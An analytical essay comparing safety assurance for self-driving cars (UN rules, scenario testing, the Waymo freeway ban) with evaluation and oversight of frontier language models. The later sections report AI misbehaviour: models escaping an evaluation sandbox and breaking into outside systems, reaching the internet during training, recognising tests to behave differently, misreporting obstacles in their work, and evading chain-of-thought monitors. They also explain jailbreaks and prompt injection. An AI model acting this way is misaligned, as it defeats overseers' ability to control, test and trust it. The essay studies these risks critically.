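Road miles accumulate too late to help a regulator decide whether a car may go on sale. In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it is sold, often under rules that countries agree through the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UN Regulation 157 was the first of these rules to let a car drive itself while the person in the driver's seat did something else. It covers automated lane keeping, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* gives its original scope as highways at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Later amendments raised the limit to 130. The regulation took effect in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record, and now has 57 parties.

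The approval authority appoints a testing organisation, called a technical service, to run or watch the tests. On a track, the car has to stay in its lane, stop for something blocking the lane, follow another vehicle, and cope with a car that cuts in. It must also deal with a stationary obstacle that appears when the vehicle ahead swerves. The technical service chooses the exact speeds and distances, so the maker cannot tune the car to a few known values. This gives the technical service more influence than a witness who watches the supplier's own procedure.

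The technical service also conducts or witnesses a drive on public roads in ordinary traffic. The drive may show that the car brakes for shadows or confuses the drivers behind it, but a single drive cannot establish a crash rate.

Most situations never come up on the track. For those, the regulation, as published on Lexploria, requires the maker to explain its safety approach to the technical service. Assessors examine how the maker identified hazards and tested its design. They also audit its safety management system, the procedures and responsibilities a company uses to control risk. Once the cars are on sale, the maker has to monitor them and report critical incidents to the authority.

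### The newer UN rules

Regulation 157 covers one function on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two much broader texts for automated driving systems, which do all the driving within their operational design domain. The two texts have largely the same contents but different legal effects.

| | Global Technical Regulation | UN Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China | 1958 agreement, whose parties recognise one another's approvals |
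| Status in early December 2026 | Adopted, but each country decides whether and how to put it into national law | Still a draft |
| Next step | National procedures | Takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object |

In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month. That was too early for Regulation 185, because its six-month objection period began only on 30 July, according to the United Nations treaty notice (2026).

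Both texts require makers to produce a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, stresses that none of these methods is enough on its own. Makers also need an audited safety management system, a safety data recorder in each vehicle, and a way to monitor the cars in service and report problems. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

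The performance requirements are mostly qualitative. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes one from the January draft: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Overall, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but neither text gives a crash rate for that driver.

This leaves a lot to guidance that countries are still writing and may adopt in March 2027. In one draft, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, makers have to explain how they worked out what a competent and careful driver would do, but no method is presumed better than another. Two makers could therefore hold their cars to different standards and both comply.

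Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer group, objected that the comparison is not enough without objective criteria for measuring it. The group supported the idea of a safety case but warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent review. This risk is greater in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, than in countries where an authority must approve them first.

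### From a description to a test

A safety case for a driverless car needs evidence about more situations than a technical service could ever stage one by one. Engineers organise these situations as scenarios, short descriptions of traffic that they turn into tests in several steps. The ranges and values below are invented.

| Level | A car cuts in |
|---|---|
| Functional: plain words | A slower car moves into our lane just ahead |
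| Abstract: a formal description that software can read | Vehicle B starts in the next lane, ahead of vehicle A and slower, and ends in A's lane |
| Logical: a range for each parameter | Our speed 20–60 km/h, its speed 10–50 km/h, gap 1–30 m, sideways speed 0.5–2 m/s |
| Concrete: one value for each parameter | 60 km/h, 40 km/h, 5 m, 1 m/s |

The tester still needs an oracle. Some cut-ins are so close that no driver could avoid a crash, so a collision does not always mean that the car failed. Regulation 157 deals with this by calculating the smallest gap at which the car must avoid one. Let v be the difference between the two speeds in metres per second. The car has 0.35 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared until the speeds match, so it must avoid a collision if

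gap > 0.35v + v²/12

The engineers measure the gap in metres when the other car's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the line. The rule applies only if the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

| Our speed | Other car's speed | The car must avoid a crash if the gap is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 50 km/h | 1.6 m |
| 60 km/h | 40 km/h | 4.5 m |
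| 60 km/h | 20 km/h | 14.2 m |

In the concrete scenario above, the gap is 5 metres and the limit is 4.5 metres, so a collision would be a failure, but it would not be if the gap were 4 metres. A sensible tester would try gaps just above the limit, as with any boundary value.

The logical scenario has four parameters. Ten values for each give 10,000 concrete tests, which a simulator can easily run. But rain, light, the road's curve, slope and grip also matter, and so do the other vehicle's size, how hard it brakes afterwards, and how close the car behind is. With these included, there are 12 parameters and a trillion tests. Testing this one type of manoeuvre would take about 317 years at a hundred simulations a second.

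Engineers therefore have to sample, and they can draw on databases of scenarios from crash reports and recorded traffic. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes European projects that let users search several of these databases at once, because no single organisation has enough data from enough countries. Engineers can also use recorded traffic to find out how often each scenario occurs. To estimate a car's risk, they multiply that frequency by the chance of a crash and the severity of its consequences, then add up the results for all the scenarios.

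Suppose cars meet one cut-in every ten miles, the driverless car crashes in one of every 100,000 cut-ins, and a tenth of those crashes injure someone. Cut-ins then cause ten injury crashes per 100 million miles. Engineers can add this to the results for junctions, pedestrians and the other scenarios on their list, and compare the total with the human rate, but the total omits crashes in any scenario they did not list.

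### Making rare events common

Even with a simulator, measuring a crash rate of one in 100,000 takes a lot of tests if most of them are easy. Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is very close, and the car crashes in a tenth of the close ones and in no others. To see about 100 crashes, the tester has to simulate ten million cut-ins.

Importance sampling gets the same answer from fewer tests. The tester deliberately generates too many dangerous cases, then gives each crash a smaller weight to correct for this. If p is a scenario's probability in real traffic and q is its probability in the test, then

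estimated crash rate = (sum of p/q over all the crashes) ÷ (number of tests)

If the tester makes half of the cut-ins close, each close one has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 1/5,000. In 2,000 tests, about 1,000 are close and about 100 end in a crash. The estimate is 100 × (1/5,000) ÷ 2,000, which is one in 100,000, as before. The uncertainty is still about ±10%, with one five-thousandth as many tests.

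The method depends on the tester knowing roughly which situations are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes in a tenth of cut-ins by vehicles towing trailers, which make up another one in 10,000. That doubles the true crash rate. If trailers appear in the other half of the tests at their natural frequency, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 2,000 tests includes one. In that case, the estimate will look as precise as before but be half the true rate. If a test did include a trailer and the car hit it, that crash would have a weight of 2 and make the estimate about 50 times too high.

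Whole journeys are harder to test than single manoeuvres because dozens of other drivers make decisions every second. Multiplying together a weight for every decision soon makes the estimate very unstable. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues dealt with this by training a neural network to change the behaviour of surrounding cars in a simulation only when a crash was possible. The cars otherwise behaved like real traffic, but at those moments the network could make one of them do something dangerous, such as cut in sharply. The program recorded how likely a real driver was to do the same and weighted the result accordingly.

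Such a network is hard to train because almost nothing that happens in ordinary driving can lead to a crash. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, so the network learned only from those.

They then drove a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track, surrounded by simulated traffic. They estimated that the method measured the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. If the same factor applied to deaths, RAND's 275 million miles would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000, few enough for a developer to drive again for every new version of the software.

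This is the most promising answer so far to RAND's arithmetic, but it covers only part of the problem. The other cars were simulated, so the experiment could not show whether the test car's sensors would have detected real ones. The weights also come from a model of how people drive. If no driver in the recordings does a certain thing, the model cannot reliably estimate how often it happens.

### Checking the simulator

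Simulated miles are only as reliable as the simulator. UN guidelines on testing automated vehicles list five things to assess: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real measurements, whether its code and data are sound, what skills its users need, and whether it suits the intended purpose. The new UN rules require manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible, and the authority can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

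Engineers check a simulator mainly by running the same concrete scenarios in it and on a track, with the acceptable difference fixed beforehand. If the limit is half a metre, and the test car stops 3.1 metres behind the other car on the track and 3.3 metres behind it in the simulator, the simulator passes that comparison. Later simulated results may still be off by up to half a metre. A simulated cut-in that ends with 20 centimetres to spare could therefore be a crash in reality, and engineers should count it as unresolved.

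Engineers can stage only a few dozen scenarios on a track, and they avoid the most dangerous ones, which are the ones they most need the simulator for. A simulator can also reproduce braking very well while modelling wet cameras or radar reflections badly. Agreement between simulator and track on stopping distances in dry weather therefore does little to show whether the car would have noticed an obstacle in rain.

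Op den Camp and de Gelder extend the same demand to the scenario database, the sampling method and the dummy vehicles on the track. An error in any of these affects the result as much as an error in the simulator does.

### The closure on Route 101

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. California restricted the service in May 2026 after Waymo's cars had entered construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, made corrections, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

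On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo again suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere but kept carrying passengers on city streets. The ban stands until the company shows that its cars respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

After the events of May, Waymo's scenarios very likely included construction work. But "construction zone" is a functional scenario that covers thousands of concrete ones, in which workers have put the cones in different places, a truck hides the sign, or the lane markings contradict the cones. A correction that works for every closure in the catalogue can still fail at a closure that isn't in it. The patrol cars differ because nothing physically blocks the road, and the right response is to stay behind them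 even when there is space to pass.

The oracle, the rule that decides whether a test passed, may matter as much as the list of scenarios. Waymo says that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If a tester counts only collisions as failures, a simulated car that drives through a closure without hitting anything passes the test. Such incidents don't appear in crash statistics either, so a car could keep entering closures and still have an excellent record on injury crashes.

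Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long warned that there may be many kinds of rare event. Suppose one car meets ten kinds of dangerous surprise, each once in 10 million miles, and another meets 10,000 kinds, each once in 10 billion miles. Both meet a surprise about once in a million miles, so nobody can tell from the early miles which of the two cars they have. If engineers fix each problem after it first appears, 100 million miles of driving will almost certainly be enough to fix all ten of the first car's problems. The same distance will reveal only about 100 of the second car's problems, leaving 99% of them in place.

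### Miles first, or the argument first?

Supporters of statistical evidence point out that human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. In a later RAND study, Kalra and David Groves argued that waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars would lead to many avoidable deaths if cars only somewhat safer than human drivers were already available. Supporters hold that safety should be judged by how many people get hurt, and that anyone can check a published crash rate without access to the software. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the institute's results showed that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers".

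Koopman puts the safety case first because data on deaths arrive only after the public has taken the risk, and by then the software has changed. In his 2022 book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, he also argues that a better average safety record is not enough. A car could cut total injuries while putting more children or road workers at risk, or while driving in ways that would be considered negligent for a human driver. Waymo's freeway incidents illustrate this objection well.

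He was the main author of the 2020 American standard UL 4600, which Peleska and colleagues applied to obstacle detection on freight trains. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* says the standard requires a safety case that covers the vehicle, its infrastructure and the developer's processes. The standard gives long lists of hazards and possible gaps that the developer must consider and calls for an independent assessment of the result, but it does not set a maximum crash rate.

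*The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) explains how engineers divide each claim into smaller ones until evidence directly supports each one. For a freeway taxi, one claim might be that the car does not enter an active construction closure. Engineers would divide this into claims that the car detects cones and signs in time, that it gives them priority over its map, and that it stops if they conflict. Simulation and track tests would support the first smaller claim, and a review of the software's design might support the second.

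UL 4600 also asks developers to choose measurements that would reveal, while the car is in service, that a claim is false. An obvious one is the number of times a car enters a closure. By that measure the claim failed in May and again in November, and no one had to wait for an injury to find out. A developer following the standard should then limit where the car drives until the argument holds again, which is roughly what California forced Waymo to do.

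The weakness of this approach is that the developer writes the argument and usually picks the assessor. A crash rate is harder to explain away, and for injuries Waymo's is now better evidence than any safety case could provide. But before a service opens, or when it moves from city streets to freeways, a regulator has no such record and must rely on the argument and its tests. Someone other than the developer still has to review them. In March 2026, according to Sidley, the United States still had no federal regulation for automated driving systems comparable to the European Union's.

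## General-purpose language models: evaluations, outside testers and safety cases

California could bar Waymo's cars from freeways because freeways are easy to identify. Such limits are much harder to set for a general-purpose language model, a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text and writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People use the same model to write software, ask about chest pains and draft contracts. As an agent, it can also run programs and use websites for hours without anyone approving each step.

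Developers test these models before release and publish the results in a document called a system card. Government institutes and independent research groups test some of them too, but the developer usually decides whether the results are good enough.

### What the tester is up against

People can word even a one-line request in more ways than anyone could test. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which trivial changes of wording or layout made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

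A language model has no fixed operational design domain either. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) discusses an assistant inside software for running clinical trials. The assistant is meant to explain the software, but a user may ask it which treatment to give a patient. Answering can count as a failure even if the advice is right. The model's supplier may also release a new version, which can change the assistant's behaviour even when the product's own code stays the same.

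Nobody can write a complete specification for a general-purpose language model. Even with a fairly clear rule, such as "Don't help people make weapons", a tester has to judge whether a particular answer about chlorine would help. The model's output is also partly random, so the same question may get a safe answer once and a harmful one the next time.

Now take a harmful answer that a model gives once in a million queries. The chance that it never appears in 10,000 tests is

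(1 − 10^-6)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that models in service handle billions of queries a day, while test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one query in a million. A developer who tests it on 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of seeing no harmful answers, yet the model should give about 1,000 of them in a billion queries.

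Under the rule for failure-free tests, a developer would need to run about 4.6 million queries without a failure to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. Running that many is feasible, but people or software would have to judge every free-text answer.

Agents add another difficulty because small risks build up over a long task. If an agent takes 1,000 actions per task and each action has a one in 100,000 chance of doing harm, about 1% of its tasks will include a harmful action. An early mistake can also lead the agent into situations that no tester had thought of.

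### Tests before release

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way of scoring the answers. The benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover health advice, false statements, obeying restrictions and honesty when a search tool is broken, among other things. Benchmarks are good for comparing versions. On one test of how safely models use a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. These figures would be failure rates in service only if the test tasks matched what users ask for.

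In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people or other models search for inputs that make a model misbehave. The Astra card covers jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round the model's refusals, and prompt injection, in which text from a web page or document contains instructions to the model that its user never intended. Red teaming finds failures much faster than random testing, just as testing driverless cars with deliberately dangerous cut-ins does. Engineers know roughly how often close cut-ins occur in traffic, so they can correct for having made the test ones too dangerous. But nobody knows how often real users will try a particular jailbreak, so a count of successful attacks does not give a failure rate.

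The card also reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and by Apollo Research, an independent group. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under voluntary agreements with developers (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

A reactor protection system that responds too slowly fails its acceptance test, but a model that crosses one of OpenAI's capability thresholds can still be released with stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI had to add stronger safeguards, and it released the model that month. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires the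 company to "sufficiently minimize" the risks before release, which leaves much more to judgement than a response-time limit of half a second.

Models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, which breaks the assumption behind every failure rate calculated so far, that a system behaves the same way in both. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real query in 1,000, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Only about 460 of 4,603 tests can then reveal the fault, so the model has a 63% chance of passing them all, compared with 1% if it recognised none. Adding similar tests would not help much if the model learned to recognise the rest. Volkswagen's diesel cars defeated emissions tests in a similar way until 2015, although in that case engineers had written the code that detected the test.

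Testing a language model can also be dangerous. Tom's Hardware reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models got around the restrictions on an internal evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and to the Australian and Canadian governments. By contrast, the protection system for Hinkley Point C could not affect a reactor while it was being tested in the factory.

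### How far outsiders resemble witnesses

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that researchers from four organisations would assess its models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The table compares these researchers with the surveyors who witness software tests on ships and with the outside groups that tested GPT-6 Astra.

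| | Ship surveyor | AISI and Apollo, testing GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Approves the test programme and watches the tests | Run their own tests on the model | Agreed models, data, records and staff |
| Timing | At the factory and on board, then after changes | Before OpenAI published the system card | During training and internal use |
| Control of the version | The test report must list the installed versions | OpenAI supplies the model | OpenAI agrees which models and checkpoints they see |
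| Power to stop a release | The society can refuse to certify the ship | None under OpenAI's framework | None, but they can publish findings |

The embedded assessors can see much more than someone who watches a finished test, but their terms are still narrow, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR, another research group, will examine one large training run and choose its own priorities within it. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

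OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. If Apollo learns something only from talking to employees, OpenAI must formally confirm it before Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. Readers should therefore know when something is missing.

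Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators the same access as employees. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to staff. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

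A more serious gap, which thezvi points out, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures. The regulator's inspectors at Hinkley Point C mainly checked this kind of compliance.

Assessors also have little time before the model changes. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, eleven weeks later. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer Astra performed much like the old one on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. At that pace, a new model could replace the one Apollo began with before its four months were over.

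Outside testers have no vote on whether a model is released. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Governments can still intervene. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

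### Forecasting failures the tests did not show

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. This gives more information than a single answer, which shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. For a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model gives to each successive token, so they can measure a chance of one in a million without running the query a million times.

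Most of the danger comes from the few worst queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that the tester fits to the ten highest values in the test set. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log Q by the same factor.

In an invented example, the worst one in 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of 10^-6, and the worst one in 1,000 has 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and is forecast to keep shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

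| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

A thousand tests would almost certainly have found nothing harmful, but the developer now expects at least one of a million queries to produce a harmful answer about once in every 15 tries.

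Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, instead of the worst ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

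The results depend heavily on a few queries. If the second measurement in the invented example had been 10^-4.5 instead of 10^-4, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 1 in 340 instead of 1 in 60.

The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source. Attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, but Jones and colleagues did not test for this. The Astra card includes a forecast based on simulated internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This brings the tests closer to real work, though OpenAI's staff are not typical users.

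The longest forecasts covered 1,000 times as many queries as the test, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the extra extrapolation would be slight. Butler and Finelli's attempt to extend a straight line of bug fixes is a reason for caution, but here a company with a billion real queries can check the forecast as they arrive. Jones and colleagues suggest using the forecast to warn when a harmful answer is becoming likely, which seems a better use for it than deciding whether to release the model.

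### A certificate for a black box

Levy and Perl want regulators to approve AI systems on the basis of a measured failure rate. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, such as glare on a camera. The developer would then have to show that the system meets the limit, using statistical tools called RoMA and gRoMA. The tools require access to the system's inputs and its confidence in each possible answer, but not to its weights.

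RoMA takes one input, makes many randomly disturbed copies of it, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), RoMA calculates how often they would exceed a danger level. For example, if the scores average 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.06, a danger level of 0.5 is six standard deviations above the average, and about one copy in a billion would exceed it.

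The highest of 1,000 such scores would probably be about 0.33, so the tester has no data near 0.5. The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the assumed shape of the curve. RoMA checks that shape first, but the check is informative only where there are scores.

When researchers changed random characters in sentences to imitate typing mistakes, language models' scores often failed RoMA's check for a normal distribution, even after a mathematical adjustment. Levy and Perl accept that this rules out a formal certificate, but point out that two of RoMA's estimates were still close to the exact figures, at 94.44% against 94.61% and 93.94% against 93.84%. That is accurate enough to compare two models, but the larger error, 0.17 percentage points, is more than a million times a failure probability of 10^-9.

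They use that target, borrowed from aviation, in an example about a car's emergency braking. gRoMA averages the results for many images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error, as EASA does for test sets. By EASA's formula, a margin of 10^-9 at 99% confidence needs about 2.6 billion billion images, which would take 84,000 years to test at a million a second. Levy and Perl say developers can calculate the number in advance, but do not give it. The target is also a rate per hour, whereas the tools measure a probability per disturbed image, and a camera may take 100,000 images an hour.

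The first half of the proposal is stronger than the second. The European Union's AI Act requires thresholds without saying what they should be, and Levy and Perl would require an authority to choose one publicly. Their certificate would also be easy to challenge, because anyone with access could repeat the test after an update. For a chatbot, though, someone would still have to define the range of disturbances, and the certificate would not cover deliberate attacks or unfamiliar kinds of input.

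### OpenAI's safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should not continue any major reinforcement learning run without structured safety documents. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each increase in capability brings new complexity.

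The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes fairly concrete guidelines, with penalties for models that try to cheat on their training tasks, records that nobody can edit afterwards, and limits on how often a model may recognise a test before training has to stop. The guidelines do not cover what happens after training.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, also covers the later stages. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. During research, the model runs in an isolated environment without live internet access, and a central system can halt its output within 35 seconds of an order. Each review works like a hold point, except that OpenAI both does the work and releases the hold.

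The four claims that Apollo will examine show what such an argument might look like, and thezvi lists them:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests do not make it try.
3. It has not tried during use inside the company.
4. If it did try, its reasoning would be detectable.

These claims depend on one another. The second is weak if the model can recognise the tests. The third is weak unless the fourth is true, because otherwise nobody would have noticed a hidden attempt. The fourth relies partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. Citing the system card, thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading this monitoring in some tests. OpenAI has said in its defence that the earlier Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

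Thezvi judged the extra monitoring and alignment checks for GPT-6.2 to be "not nothing" but probably not enough if it mattered most. Having an outside group test the claims is the best answer so far to Leveson's complaint about one-sided safety cases, and it would be better if the group could also choose which claims to test.

### Monitors that read internal activity

When the model's written reasoning may be unreliable, a monitor can instead use the numbers the network computes internally. The simplest kind multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a score for, say, deception. Such monitors serve much the same purpose as the run-time monitors proposed for aircraft.

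OpenAI checks every token that a monitored model produces. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated investigators then study anything suspicious, and OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the model. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed.

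Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a trial of OpenAI's new monitoring system on recorded activity from the Hugging Face break-in. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what that incident looked like. An incident in September was a fairer test. A model in training found a way onto the live internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither case shows how many incidents the monitors miss.

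### Government evaluators inside the companies

American oversight of these models is still mostly voluntary. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that includes internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Some states go further. Illinois, for example, will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

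*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable if their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

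Anthropic has been promoting a different bill. CNA reports that the draft would let companies pay registered evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could ask a judge to suspend the model. The danger would have to threaten more than a billion dollars in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The bill also shares a weakness of the Common Criteria, because companies could pay their own evaluators.

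Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. Trump has encouraged the industry to regulate itself and resists anything that might slow it down. In Tom's Hardware, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine, but that the companies also have commercial reasons to want rules because cheaper rivals are catching up.

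Resident evaluators could see failed runs that nobody invited them to watch, like the British staff who worked beside the supplier of Hinkley Point C's back-up system. But it is hard to find enough evaluators who understand what they are seeing. Hatheway points out that most researchers able to evaluate these models work for the companies that build them, and she doubts that reviews directly influenced by the industry would be independent. The FAA had the authority to question the 737 MAX's software but knew too little about MCAS to do so effectively.
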